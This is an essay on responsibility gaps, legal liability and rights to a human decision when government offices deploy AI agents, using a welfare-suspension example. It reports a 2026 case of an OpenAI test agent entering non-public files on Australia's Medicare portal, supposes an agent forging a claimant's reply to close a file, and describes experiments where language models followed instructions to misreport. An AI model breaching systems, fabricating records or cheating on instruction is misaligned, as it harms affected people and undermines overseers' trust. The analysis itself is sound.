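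Daniel Tigard goes further than Königs and denies that there is any responsibility gap. In Danaher's summary, Tigard argues that if we can trace a harm to a human being, that person is responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then there is still no gap, because nobody was ever the right person to blame.

Whether Tigard is right depends partly on what resentment is for. *Responsibility gaps and technology* treats the place of such attitudes as one of the main unresolved questions, and locates the problem in how we think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology. If resentment makes sense only towards someone who already deserves blame, the cleaner has no complaint when everybody took care. But if resentment is also a way of demanding an answer, she has lost something, because before the office bought the agent she could have demanded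 an answer from an official.

Somebody could volunteer to answer for the harm. Nyholm and Lang, writing about healthcare AI whose workings are opaque, propose that those involved should take on some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. The director could announce, before the agent starts work, that he will answer personally for every wrongful suspension. He still would not deserve blame for an error he could not have prevented, but the cleaner would know whom to write to, and he would have a reason to find out what the agent was doing.

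### Choices that nobody should have to answer for

Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He is thinking of tragic choices, in which two moral duties conflict and a person cannot meet both. His examples include doctors who had too few ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

In his view, people cope with such choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic. They can take responsibility, which develops moral character but may bring distress and undeserved blame. Or they can delegate the choice to somebody else, who then carries the burden. Delegating to a machine has a special advantage because, as far as we know, machines do not suffer. But people get the full benefit only if they do not trace responsibility for the choice back to whoever delegated it.

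Suppose the benefits office can fund a hundred emergency grants, but three hundred families are in desperate need. An official who chooses among them may be distressed about the two hundred she refused. Handing the choice to a machine could relieve her, but so could a lottery, and Danaher accepts that lotteries are sometimes the answer. He prefers a machine when some claims are stronger than others and someone or something has to weigh them.

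Danaher's defence covers only choices without a right answer, made by a reliable system. It does not help the office in the cleaner's case, because she was entitled to her money and the agent got it wrong. Danaher wants people to decide openly beforehand whether a choice has a right answer, and he knows that organisations could abuse the idea. A ministry short of money would be tempted to describe every refusal as tragic. Critics use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's part in an outcome by passing the decision to a machine.

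A harder problem is that Danaher sometimes favours systems that do not show how they weigh one claim against another, because a clear ranking makes the tragedy more painful. This may spare the official some pain, but it leaves a family that got nothing without an explanation, and a public body usually has to give reasons. Even in the grants case, the minister is responsible for the decision to offer a hundred grants rather than three hundred.

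### Counting the blame, role by role

One way to find out whether any blame is left over is to work out how much blame each person deserves. List holds that people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they played one of three roles. People who knowingly and willingly operate the system have an enacting role. Owners, providers and regulators, who allow its use, have an authorising role. Those who create the system or the policy behind it have a designing role.

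In the cleaner's case, the caseworker enacted the suspension only in a weak sense, since she left a name on a list without seeing that the letter had come back. The director authorised the agent and its deadline, the analyst designed the matching rule, and both knew enough to have chosen better. The supplier may or may not have tested the software on people with irregular wages. Once we count what each of them did and knew, it is hard to see what blame is missing. A single official who knew everything these people knew between them would deserve more blame than any one of them, but not much more than the director.

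Suppose the office did everything well. It tested the agent on claimants with irregular wages, checked addresses every month and gave caseworkers enough time. The cleaner replies to the letter, the agent misreads an unusual phrase, and the caseworker approves a summary that gives her no reason for doubt. A human official who misread the letter so badly would deserve some blame. Here nobody deserves any, so all three parts of Himmelreich's definition hold and there is a gap. The gap is small, because a tired official who read a letter carelessly would deserve only a little blame.

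The gap would be larger if the agent had invented a reply from the cleaner to close her file. A human official who did that would have committed a serious wrong. But if the supplier had looked for such behaviour and found none, and the office had no reason to expect it, nobody would deserve anything like the blame due to that official. Matthias's argument depends on cases like this. They become rarer as people learn what AI agents do, because a supplier that has heard of one forged reply has reason to look for others.

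List defends the possibility of such gaps by comparing AI systems to grown-up children. Parents shape a child, but we do not normally hold them responsible for what the child does as an adult. The comparison fits today's AI agents poorly. We excuse the parents largely because the adult child can answer for herself, which an AI agent cannot do. Parents also do not usually delegate their work to their grown children. A ministry that uses an AI agent is more like an employer, and employers often have to pay for wrongs they did not commit.

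On the group-agent view, the ministry could also bear some of the responsibility that remains after individuals have been assigned their share. But if its procedures were as careful as its people, it has the same excuse they do. Treating a mixed organisation as an agent therefore closes the responsibility gap only when the organisation itself was at fault.

### Who pays

The cleaner needs to pay her rent whether or not anyone deserves blame. Legal liability does not require moral blame, so the law can make someone pay even where a responsibility gap remains.

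*Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, shows that ordinary law can hold an organisation responsible for what its chatbot says. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his trip, and the airline refused to pay it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees.

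The ruling does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that answers questions is simpler than an AI agent. The ruling also rested on Air Canada's lack of care, so Moffatt might have lost if the airline had tested the chatbot thoroughly.

An anonymous reviewer of List's article suggested a way round this. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, not by what the defendant was thinking. A court could therefore ask whether the AI agent acted unreasonably while serving the purposes of the organisation that used it. If it did, the court could make the organisation pay, much as an employer pays for harm an employee causes. The agent would not need to understand morality. The benefits office would then have to pay for the misread letter even though it had tested everything.

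Strict liability goes further and applies even when nobody has acted unreasonably. List thinks it would encourage owners and operators to make their systems safe and to insure against the remaining risk, but he treats it as a fallback. He mainly proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible for what it does. A licence would require assets, guarantees or insurance to compensate victims. He would put a similar condition on powerful organisations.

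Michael Da Silva criticises both halves of the proposal in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that reasons morally, and a medical system might diagnose patients better than doctors do without moral reasoning. Regulators can check how well it works and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, so he sees no need to require moral agency as well. He also thinks it would be unfair to make a legal representative liable for everything, since the original problem was that no human being was fully responsible. Company directors have at least agreed to answer for the company and have some control over it, whereas a programmer may lose contact with software that changes after its sale. Da Silva suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would pay injured patients without making anyone liable.

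His point about moral agency is persuasive. The unfairness argument is strong against making an individual programmer pay, but much weaker against making the organisation that uses the system pay. The ministry bought the agent to save money, decides how many claims the agent handles, and can spread the cost of errors over its whole budget. Requiring it to pay does not imply that it did anything wrong. The effect of no-fault insurance would depend on who funds it. If the users of AI systems pay premiums that rise with the harm they cause, the scheme comes close to strict liability. If taxpayers fund it at a flat rate, victims are compensated but the users have less reason to be careful.

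European law has moved towards product liability rather than special rules on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the requirement of fault but helped victims prove their case. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

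The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must show a defect, damage and a link between them, though courts can presume some of these elements where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive would still do little for the cleaner, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, while a suspended benefit and unpaid rent are purely financial losses. She would have to rely on her appeal or on national law.

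Lawmakers could instead make the AI system itself liable. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended considering, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. List is sympathetic to limited legal personhood, because companies also need a legal status to own property, sign contracts and pay damages. But an AI agent has only the money someone gives it. If the supplier put a small sum in the agent's name and liability were limited to that sum, personhood would protect the supplier and leave the cleaner worse off.

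Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and inanimate objects. In 2024, Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI systems as legal persons. Such laws prevent a company from arguing that its software is the proper defendant, but they do not decide whether the company, its customer or its supplier has to pay.

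### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked it to research medical spending. The company said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian government described the impact as low.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

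| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
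| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The minister's staff tell the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |

The portal's operator therefore learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and at least 30 days after OpenAI knew. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

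On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he conceded the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. It had waited because it wanted to know more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. OpenAI now notifies affected organisations at once, even if it does not yet know exactly what happened.

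The breach had a responsible party. OpenAI designed the model, authorised the test and ran it, so one company held all three of List's roles. In the benefits office, by contrast, the ministry and its supplier can each say the other is responsible. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" could have begun an argument like Matthias's, but Kwon did not use it to deny responsibility for the breach, which he said should not have happened.

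It is harder to say how much blame OpenAI deserves for the breach itself. The model lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have, which counts against the company. On the other hand, the attack on the software platform Hugging Face, which showed the world what such agents might do, came only in July. Blame for the four weeks of silence after 12 August is easier to assign, because by then people knew what the agent had done and could report it without relying on an unpredictable machine.

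OpenAI did not give a timely account of the breach. In Bovens's terms, it did not begin to inform anyone until September, and a forum could not question it in public until October. The judging continues, with a taskforce reviewing the breach and the government considering whether it broke Australian law. OpenAI has so far suffered embarrassment but no legal penalty. The committee also had to question Kwon because the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

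The government caused part of the delay. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for a day and a half, and two weeks passed between its arrival and the public announcement. During that time, the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. Checking the facts first was reasonable, but the public was waiting for an account from ministers as well as the company.

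Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told it. A forum cannot question anyone about a harm it has not heard of, so the whole process depended on OpenAI's decision to report itself. The government is now considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Strict liability would not have revealed the breach any sooner, and without a penalty for silence, it might have given the company a reason to say nothing.

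## Whether some decisions should be kept for people

If the ministry immediately reported every error, explained it and compensated the claimant, somebody would answer for every wrongful suspension. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces the ethical risk of AI to the displacement of human responsibility, so on that view little would remain to object to. Other writers think it would still be wrong to hand over some decisions, even to an AI agent that made no more mistakes than a person. Their opponents reply that people decide so slowly and inconsistently that insisting on human decisions also does harm.

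### What a correct decision can lack

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, an article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that letting AI decide someone's case can degrade her dignity even if the decision is right. She is concerned with decisions that can change a life, made by people who already have duties to the person concerned, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor treating a patient. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

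1. People are entitled to "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that we owe others simply because they are moral agents.
2. When a decision can change someone's life, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. She must appreciate what it means for this particular life, endorse it as her own and communicate it.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. An official who merely passes on its conclusion does not bear it either.
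4. So leaving such a decision to AI fails to respect the person, whether or not the decision is correct.

This is different from a responsibility gap, because nothing needs to have gone wrong. Susienka also thinks that people who hand over decisions harm themselves, because they get less practice in moral judgement and lose the sense that they are responsible for their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her has to keep considering whether the law is right. Similarly, a caseworker who had to stop people's money herself might begin to doubt the fourteen-day deadline.

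Many human decisions fail this standard too. The caseworker had thirty seconds for each name, so she could have given the cleaner little recognition. Susienka could say that the office should give caseworkers more time, but then her argument is as much about rushed officials as about AI. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software that recommends rulings on unemployment benefits, based on hearing transcripts and evidence, with the aim of cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each recommendation and signs it if she agrees. A person therefore formally decides every case, but it is doubtful that she could bear the weight of a decision in that time. Susienka herself expects that people who could override AI would seldom do so.

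She also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, when each person deserves to be judged on her own case. This objection applies more to a risk score than to an AI agent that reads the cleaner's own payslips and letters, because the agent is considering her case, though it can still get the case wrong.

Susienka would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, which someone who has suffered from biased courts might prefer. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, for example where the alternative is a long delay. She wants public deliberation to settle which decisions to protect. She therefore concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

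### Whether citizens can check how power is used

Everyone the ministry governs has an interest in how it decides, including people who never claim a benefit. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how the powerful use it, and who has the right to use it. Good results answer only the first question, so the subjects of a wise and kind dictator still have reason to overthrow him even if he produces excellent results.

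Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if citizens can find out whether the right people are using it in the right way. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper, neither you nor any bystander can establish that the constable has the authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to grant it.

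Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions to a reasonably competent citizen. They must be able to show which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised its use, but they need not explain every calculation inside an AI model. Lazar thinks they owe this explanation first to the political community and only then to the individual. If the ministry cannot say how its agent matches records because the supplier calls the method a trade secret, every citizen has grounds for complaint, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

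Danaher makes a related argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. Danaher worries that under algocracy people could no longer take part in public decisions or understand them, and that these decisions need such participation and understanding to be legitimate. This worry applies even if algorithms reach better decisions than people do, which could seem a reason to let them rule, just as some philosophers have wanted to give power to experts. *Public Conception of Political Authority*, a book chapter, similarly holds that a legitimate authority acts "in our name" and not merely "for us", which requires rules that reflect citizens' perspective.

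None of this shows that a human must make each decision. Lazar thinks algorithmic systems could in principle meet his demands, and a well-documented AI agent that parliament had approved might meet them better than a secretive official. His requirement is also open to dispute, since a government might be legitimate even if ordinary observers could not tell.

The argument from legitimacy is stronger when applied to the choices behind the system. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor data, from political ones, in which officials fail to define and authorise trade-offs between values. Whoever sets the agent's threshold decides, perhaps without noticing, how many people like the cleaner may wrongly lose their money for each overpayment the office prevents. A caseworker who reviews one suspension at a time never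 sees this trade-off, and Santoro calls the belief that such review keeps the system accountable the "oversight fallacy".

### Mercy and the unforeseen case

People can also notice what a rule's writers did not foresee. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq retells the case in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), but he does not think it justifies a general right to have a person decide.

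If the system lacks a fact that matters, Huq would rather improve the system for everyone than rely on officials to correct its decisions one by one. That seems right in the long run, but it does not help the person who loses her home in the meantime. The office may also need to review individual cases to discover that the fact is missing, and Huq accepts that such reviews can help diagnose wider problems.

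His argument concerned machine-learning tools that consider a predetermined set of facts. An AI agent can read a letter in which a claimant mentions something nobody anticipated, so the case for a human reader is weaker, although the agent still has to recognise that the new fact matters.

Mercy is different because an official who shows it knows what the rule requires and chooses not to enforce it. Huq points out that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it cannot be the basis of a right. But an office can still have good reason to allow it. The office could instruct an AI agent to write off small debts in cases of hardship, though this might just be a more lenient rule. If mercy requires someone who has the authority to enforce a rule and decides not to, the agent cannot show it.

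### The harm of refusing a better decider

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, cites a study of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. For many of these applicants, which judge they got probably mattered more than anything they could say.

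Sunstein argues that algorithms can eliminate noise, because an algorithm normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. He thinks well-built algorithms can also reduce bias, though he accepts that algorithms can reproduce discrimination in their data. He relies partly on research on bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who calculated that an algorithm could have reduced crime by released defendants by up to about 25% without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to about 42% without more crime. These figures come from simulations, and real judges might not have followed the algorithm.

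Sunstein's point about noise applies less clearly to AI agents. An agent built on a language model may reach different decisions when two claimants describe the same facts in different words, or even when it handles the same file twice. An office would have to test for this before claiming that its agent was more consistent than its caseworkers.

Delay also harms people. If each ruling takes three hours and thousands of people are waiting, some will fall behind with their rent before anyone reads their files. They might reasonably prefer a quick decision by an AI agent to a considerate one that arrives too late.

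Huq gives an example of how refusing a better decider can lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool under community pressure, although the tool was very good at identifying defective water pipes. The people who took over the decisions found defective pipes far less often.

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects such as shifts in social power. He finds that none supports a general right. European data protection law already contains a version of this right, but he would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", based on sound data and respecting due process, privacy and equality.

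He argues that adding a person can make a system less accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked much like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Appeals to a person may not correct a system's errors, because those who appeal may be the better-off or better-informed claimants rather than those the system has wronged. The official hearing an appeal also has to distinguish honest claimants from dishonest ones, and will sometimes get it wrong.

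Huq doubts that human decisions always respect people's dignity more. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to explain her life to a powerful stranger who might dislike her, and she may prefer an impersonal system. This is a good objection to forcing a human decision on her, but a weaker one to Susienka's position, which would let people choose an AI judge. Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, although his article argues against a general one. Still, their views are closer than this suggests, because Huq also thinks that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component.

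Others share some of Huq's doubts. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up his suggestion that we should insist on better decisions, whether by people or by machines. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He still wants the law to support human agency, in ways that do not depend only on a person in the loop. One possibility is an individual right to contest AI decisions, which Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose in *The Right to Contest AI*. The cleaner could use such a right whoever had made the first decision.

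Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from the flaws of human judgement. They say these arguments miss much of the complexity of deciding about people, which involves emotional and moral considerations. A fair comparison of results should show whether those considerations make decisions more accurate. Anyone who thinks they matter for some other reason needs to explain that reason.

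### Results, reasons and the standing of the decider

The two sides disagree partly because they differ on whether a decision's value lies in its result, the reasons behind it, or the standing of whoever made it.

Evidence is most useful for settling disputes about results. The benefits office could give the same 200 files to its AI agent and to several caseworkers, and have a panel with all the facts check the answers. This would show how often each was wrong, how much the caseworkers disagreed with each other, and whether claimants with irregular wages fared worse. Successful appeals are weaker evidence, because many people who have been wronged never appeal.

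Some decisions cannot be checked against a correct answer. Lazar gives the example of a judge who detains a defendant because a system predicts that he will offend. Nobody will know what the defendant would have done if the judge had released him. Lazar uses this example to answer the objection that most of us would choose a medical treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Trials can show that the treatment works, and patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests align with their own. People subject to public power often have neither assurance.

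An agent's stated reasons can be partly tested. If the agent says it suspended the cleaner because her pay had risen, the office can remove the back payment from her file and see whether the agent still suspends her. Huq responds to demands for explanation by arguing that human minds are opaque too. Lazar answers that an official can explain what evidence she used and which rule she followed without anyone looking inside her mind, and the office can ask the same of an AI system.

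No such test can settle whether the decider must be a person. Susienka's argument already supposes that the AI gets the answer right, so a lower error rate would not refute it. Surveys do not settle the question either. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and sees this as a reason to ask why people have lost trust in one another. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, but people who no longer wanted human decisions might still be entitled to them. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have relied on moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. Surveys can measure political support and error rates can help analyse the problem, but the moral claim has to be supported by argument.

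Evidence can still show what is lost by insisting on a human decider. Suppose the office considers 400 suspensions a month, and the AI agent would get 20 of them wrong while unhurried caseworkers would get 32 wrong. Keeping the decision for people then means that twelve more claimants wrongly lose their money every month. A defender of the dignity argument must say whether recognition for all 400 is worth that. If the error rates are equal, keeping the decision for people only takes up caseworkers' time, and the argument looks much stronger.

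### Three decisions compared

Five questions help to show how far the disagreement reaches in practice.

| | Renewing a parking permit | Suspending a benefit | Removing a child from a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | A fee and some inconvenience | Food and rent | The child's safety and the family's life together |
| Can it be reversed? | Yes, with a refund of any fines | In part: the office can repay the money but cannot undo an eviction | Hardly: the child may return, but nobody can give back the lost time |
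| How much room is there for discretion? | Little: the address and vehicle qualify or they do not | Some: records can have several explanations | A great deal: every family is different |
| Can the person appeal? | Yes, and waiting does little harm | Yes, but perhaps not before the rent is due | Yes, but the child may live elsewhere meanwhile |
| Does it need moral judgement? | Almost none | Some, especially about stopping money while in doubt | Yes, throughout |

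Both sides can accept an AI agent renewing parking permits. No council officer needs to take moral responsibility for each decision, and a wrongful refusal can be corrected. Lazar would still want the council to be able to explain the system as a whole, because many small decisions can have a large combined effect. For example, if the agent kept refusing carers who park outside a relative's house, residents should be able to find out why.

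In the benefits case, Susienka and Huq can agree that elected politicians should decide how to weigh wrongful suspensions against overpayments, and that an AI agent may compare records. They can probably also agree that the agent may restore payments by itself, but they disagree about whether it may stop payments by itself. Susienka's argument supports keeping that step for a caseworker with enough time to consider it, at least where the claimant depends on the money. Huq would object that the caseworker will make new mistakes, and that money paid to someone not entitled to it is not available for someone in need.

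A compromise is to let the AI agent continue payments on its own but let only a person stop them. Huq is sceptical of human review that applies only to unfavourable decisions, because it relies on reviewers to correct the right errors. The case for it here is that wrongly stopping payments can do more harm than wrongly continuing them, since the office can often recover a month's overpayment but the cleaner cannot recover a lost home. If the office found that its caseworkers wrongly stopped more payments than the agent would have, only the argument from standing would still support the compromise.

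Almost everyone would have a person decide whether to remove a child from home, though for different reasons. A social worker has to judge how much danger justifies separating a family, and Huq would not give that moral question to a machine. The accuracy of these decisions is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a removed child if she had stayed.

Software can still inform the decision. Santoro reports that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses machine-learning risk scores in its child welfare screening. If such a score identifies children in danger whom social workers would miss, refusing to look at it could lead to a child's death. Susienka can accept the score as evidence, as long as the social worker makes her own judgement rather than simply following the number.

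The remaining disagreement is whether people should keep this decision permanently. Someone who cares only about results keeps it for people because no machine has been shown to make it better, and would reconsider if one were. On Susienka's view, the parents could say even then that no one had faced what the decision meant for their family.

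## What experiments show about people who delegate to AI and people who check it

Reserving a decision for people does little for the parents if the social worker approves whatever the software recommends. Delegating the decision is also risky, because people may ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves. Researchers have tested both concerns, mostly on volunteers doing simple tasks. The results from before 2025 are partly dated because they usually concern software that only gives advice, but newer experiments with AI agents confirm some of them.

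### Honesty when a machine does the reporting

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people in the United States to watch ten die rolls on a screen and report the results. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

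| How people instructed the machine | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine: they reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Rules: they said which number to report for each possible roll | Every number matched the roll | About 75% |
| Training data: they chose one of three sets of example reports | They chose the accurate set | About 50% |
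| Goal: they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | They chose the accuracy end | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the machine groups decide whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of giving an instruction. Someone who writes "if I roll a one, report a six" has to admit to herself that she is cheating, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to make the money. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, where they have no such excuse, and the researchers had not expected this.

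The 15% figure is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Some people who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it as cheating. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers that would be reported, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held.

In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human and once for a machine. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no evidence that they asked the machine for more. In a fourth experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but real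 difference. How people give instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine receives them.

The recipients' responses differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. In the die task, three of the four still complied most of the time when given a general reminder about fairness, and stopped doing so only when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the person's instructions.

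The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are now old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to what current models would do. The results for dials and rules do not depend on the models, because they record what people asked for.

### How far a die roll carries over to an organisation

According to Köbis and colleagues, the die task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling outside the laboratory. But the participants acted alone, kept the money and gained little by cheating. Ten honest reports earned about 35 cents on average, and falsely reporting ten sixes earned 60.

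The director of a benefits office does not keep the money the office saves, and he has lawyers and auditors who may object to an instruction. But he may also have a savings target and colleagues who all want to meet it. Köbis and colleagues accept that their tasks left out collusion and other social pressures, so the experiments cannot show whether an office would be more or less honest than a person acting alone.

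The finding about instructions probably carries over best to organisations. "Suspend payment if no reply comes within fourteen days" is a rule, and whoever writes it can see what it will do to someone who has moved. "Reduce overpayments by a tenth" is closer to the dial used in the experiments. An AI agent could meet that target by suspending payments to people who are entitled to them, without anyone in the office having asked for that. The experiments are a good reason to be suspicious of targets that leave the method open, though it would be wrong to expect honesty to fall to 15%.

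People can also delegate by choosing an agent based on its past behaviour. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various agents had previously reported their dice rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A ministry does something similar if it chooses software based on how much money it saved elsewhere, without asking how those savings were made.

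Some of this is an old problem with delegation in general. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, an older article, cites an experiment without machines in which people could choose who would decide how much of their money to give away, and tended to choose whoever gave least. In the article's own experiment, however, people behaved more cooperatively when artificial agents acted for them. Members of a group had to put enough money into a common fund or risk losing what they had kept. A selfish instruction in that game could therefore lose people their own money, whereas in the die task it simply earned them more.

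Newer evidence also suggests that delegation does not necessarily make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who could secretly delegate decisions to a language model did so about 41% of the time. Their partners did not know whether they faced a person or a model, and payoffs were about the same as when partners knew they faced a person (0.71 against 0.69 on the study's index). People were also about as generous to a model that somebody had chosen to delegate to as to one that had taken over at random.

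In the last two experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants did the tasks themselves and also delegated them. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future. The researchers suggest making this the default. That could work for a person filling in her own tax return, but a caseworker does not have that choice once the ministry has bought the software.

### Whether people feel less responsible

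People who delegate might also feel less responsible for the result, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on cheating. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between being held responsible and having a sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to others. The article reports research on what influences drivers' decisions to take back control of a self-driving car. The more drivers trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over in an emergency. They generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of being in control did not significantly affect whether they intended to step in.

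These findings are about what drivers intended, and trust may be correlated with inattention without causing it. Still, they suggest that asking people whether they feel responsible is a bad way to find out whether they are paying attention. A caseworker who had hardly looked at the suspensions could sincerely tell a committee that they were her responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

Other people may blame the caseworker when something goes wrong, whatever she feels. That would make her what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that a human operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

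One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at high altitude suddenly had to. They made serious mistakes, which public accounts focused on. Elish wants people to also consider how automation had left the pilots with little practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

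Experiments support part of her idea. In research published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to divide the blame for imagined crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

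So people do not automatically blame the human for a machine's error, but a human error seems to draw attention away from the machine's. This is bad for the caseworker, because the AI agent misread the back payment but she also failed to reverse the suspension, and in such a case observers would blame the machine less. The experiment is old, though, and it was about cars. A parliamentary committee that knows she had thirty seconds for each name might judge her more fairly, and it can also question the director and the supplier, who have no counterpart in the car experiment.

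A rule that a person must check every decision can create a crumple zone, because it means there is always someone to blame for an error. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules move accountability from agency leaders, who decide how a system works, to frontline staff with little power over it. The file will name those staff whether or not they deserve the blame.

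### Following advice too much and too little

Green's article is the main review of human oversight rules from before AI agents. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight of government algorithms. Some documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" oversight, usually without defining it.

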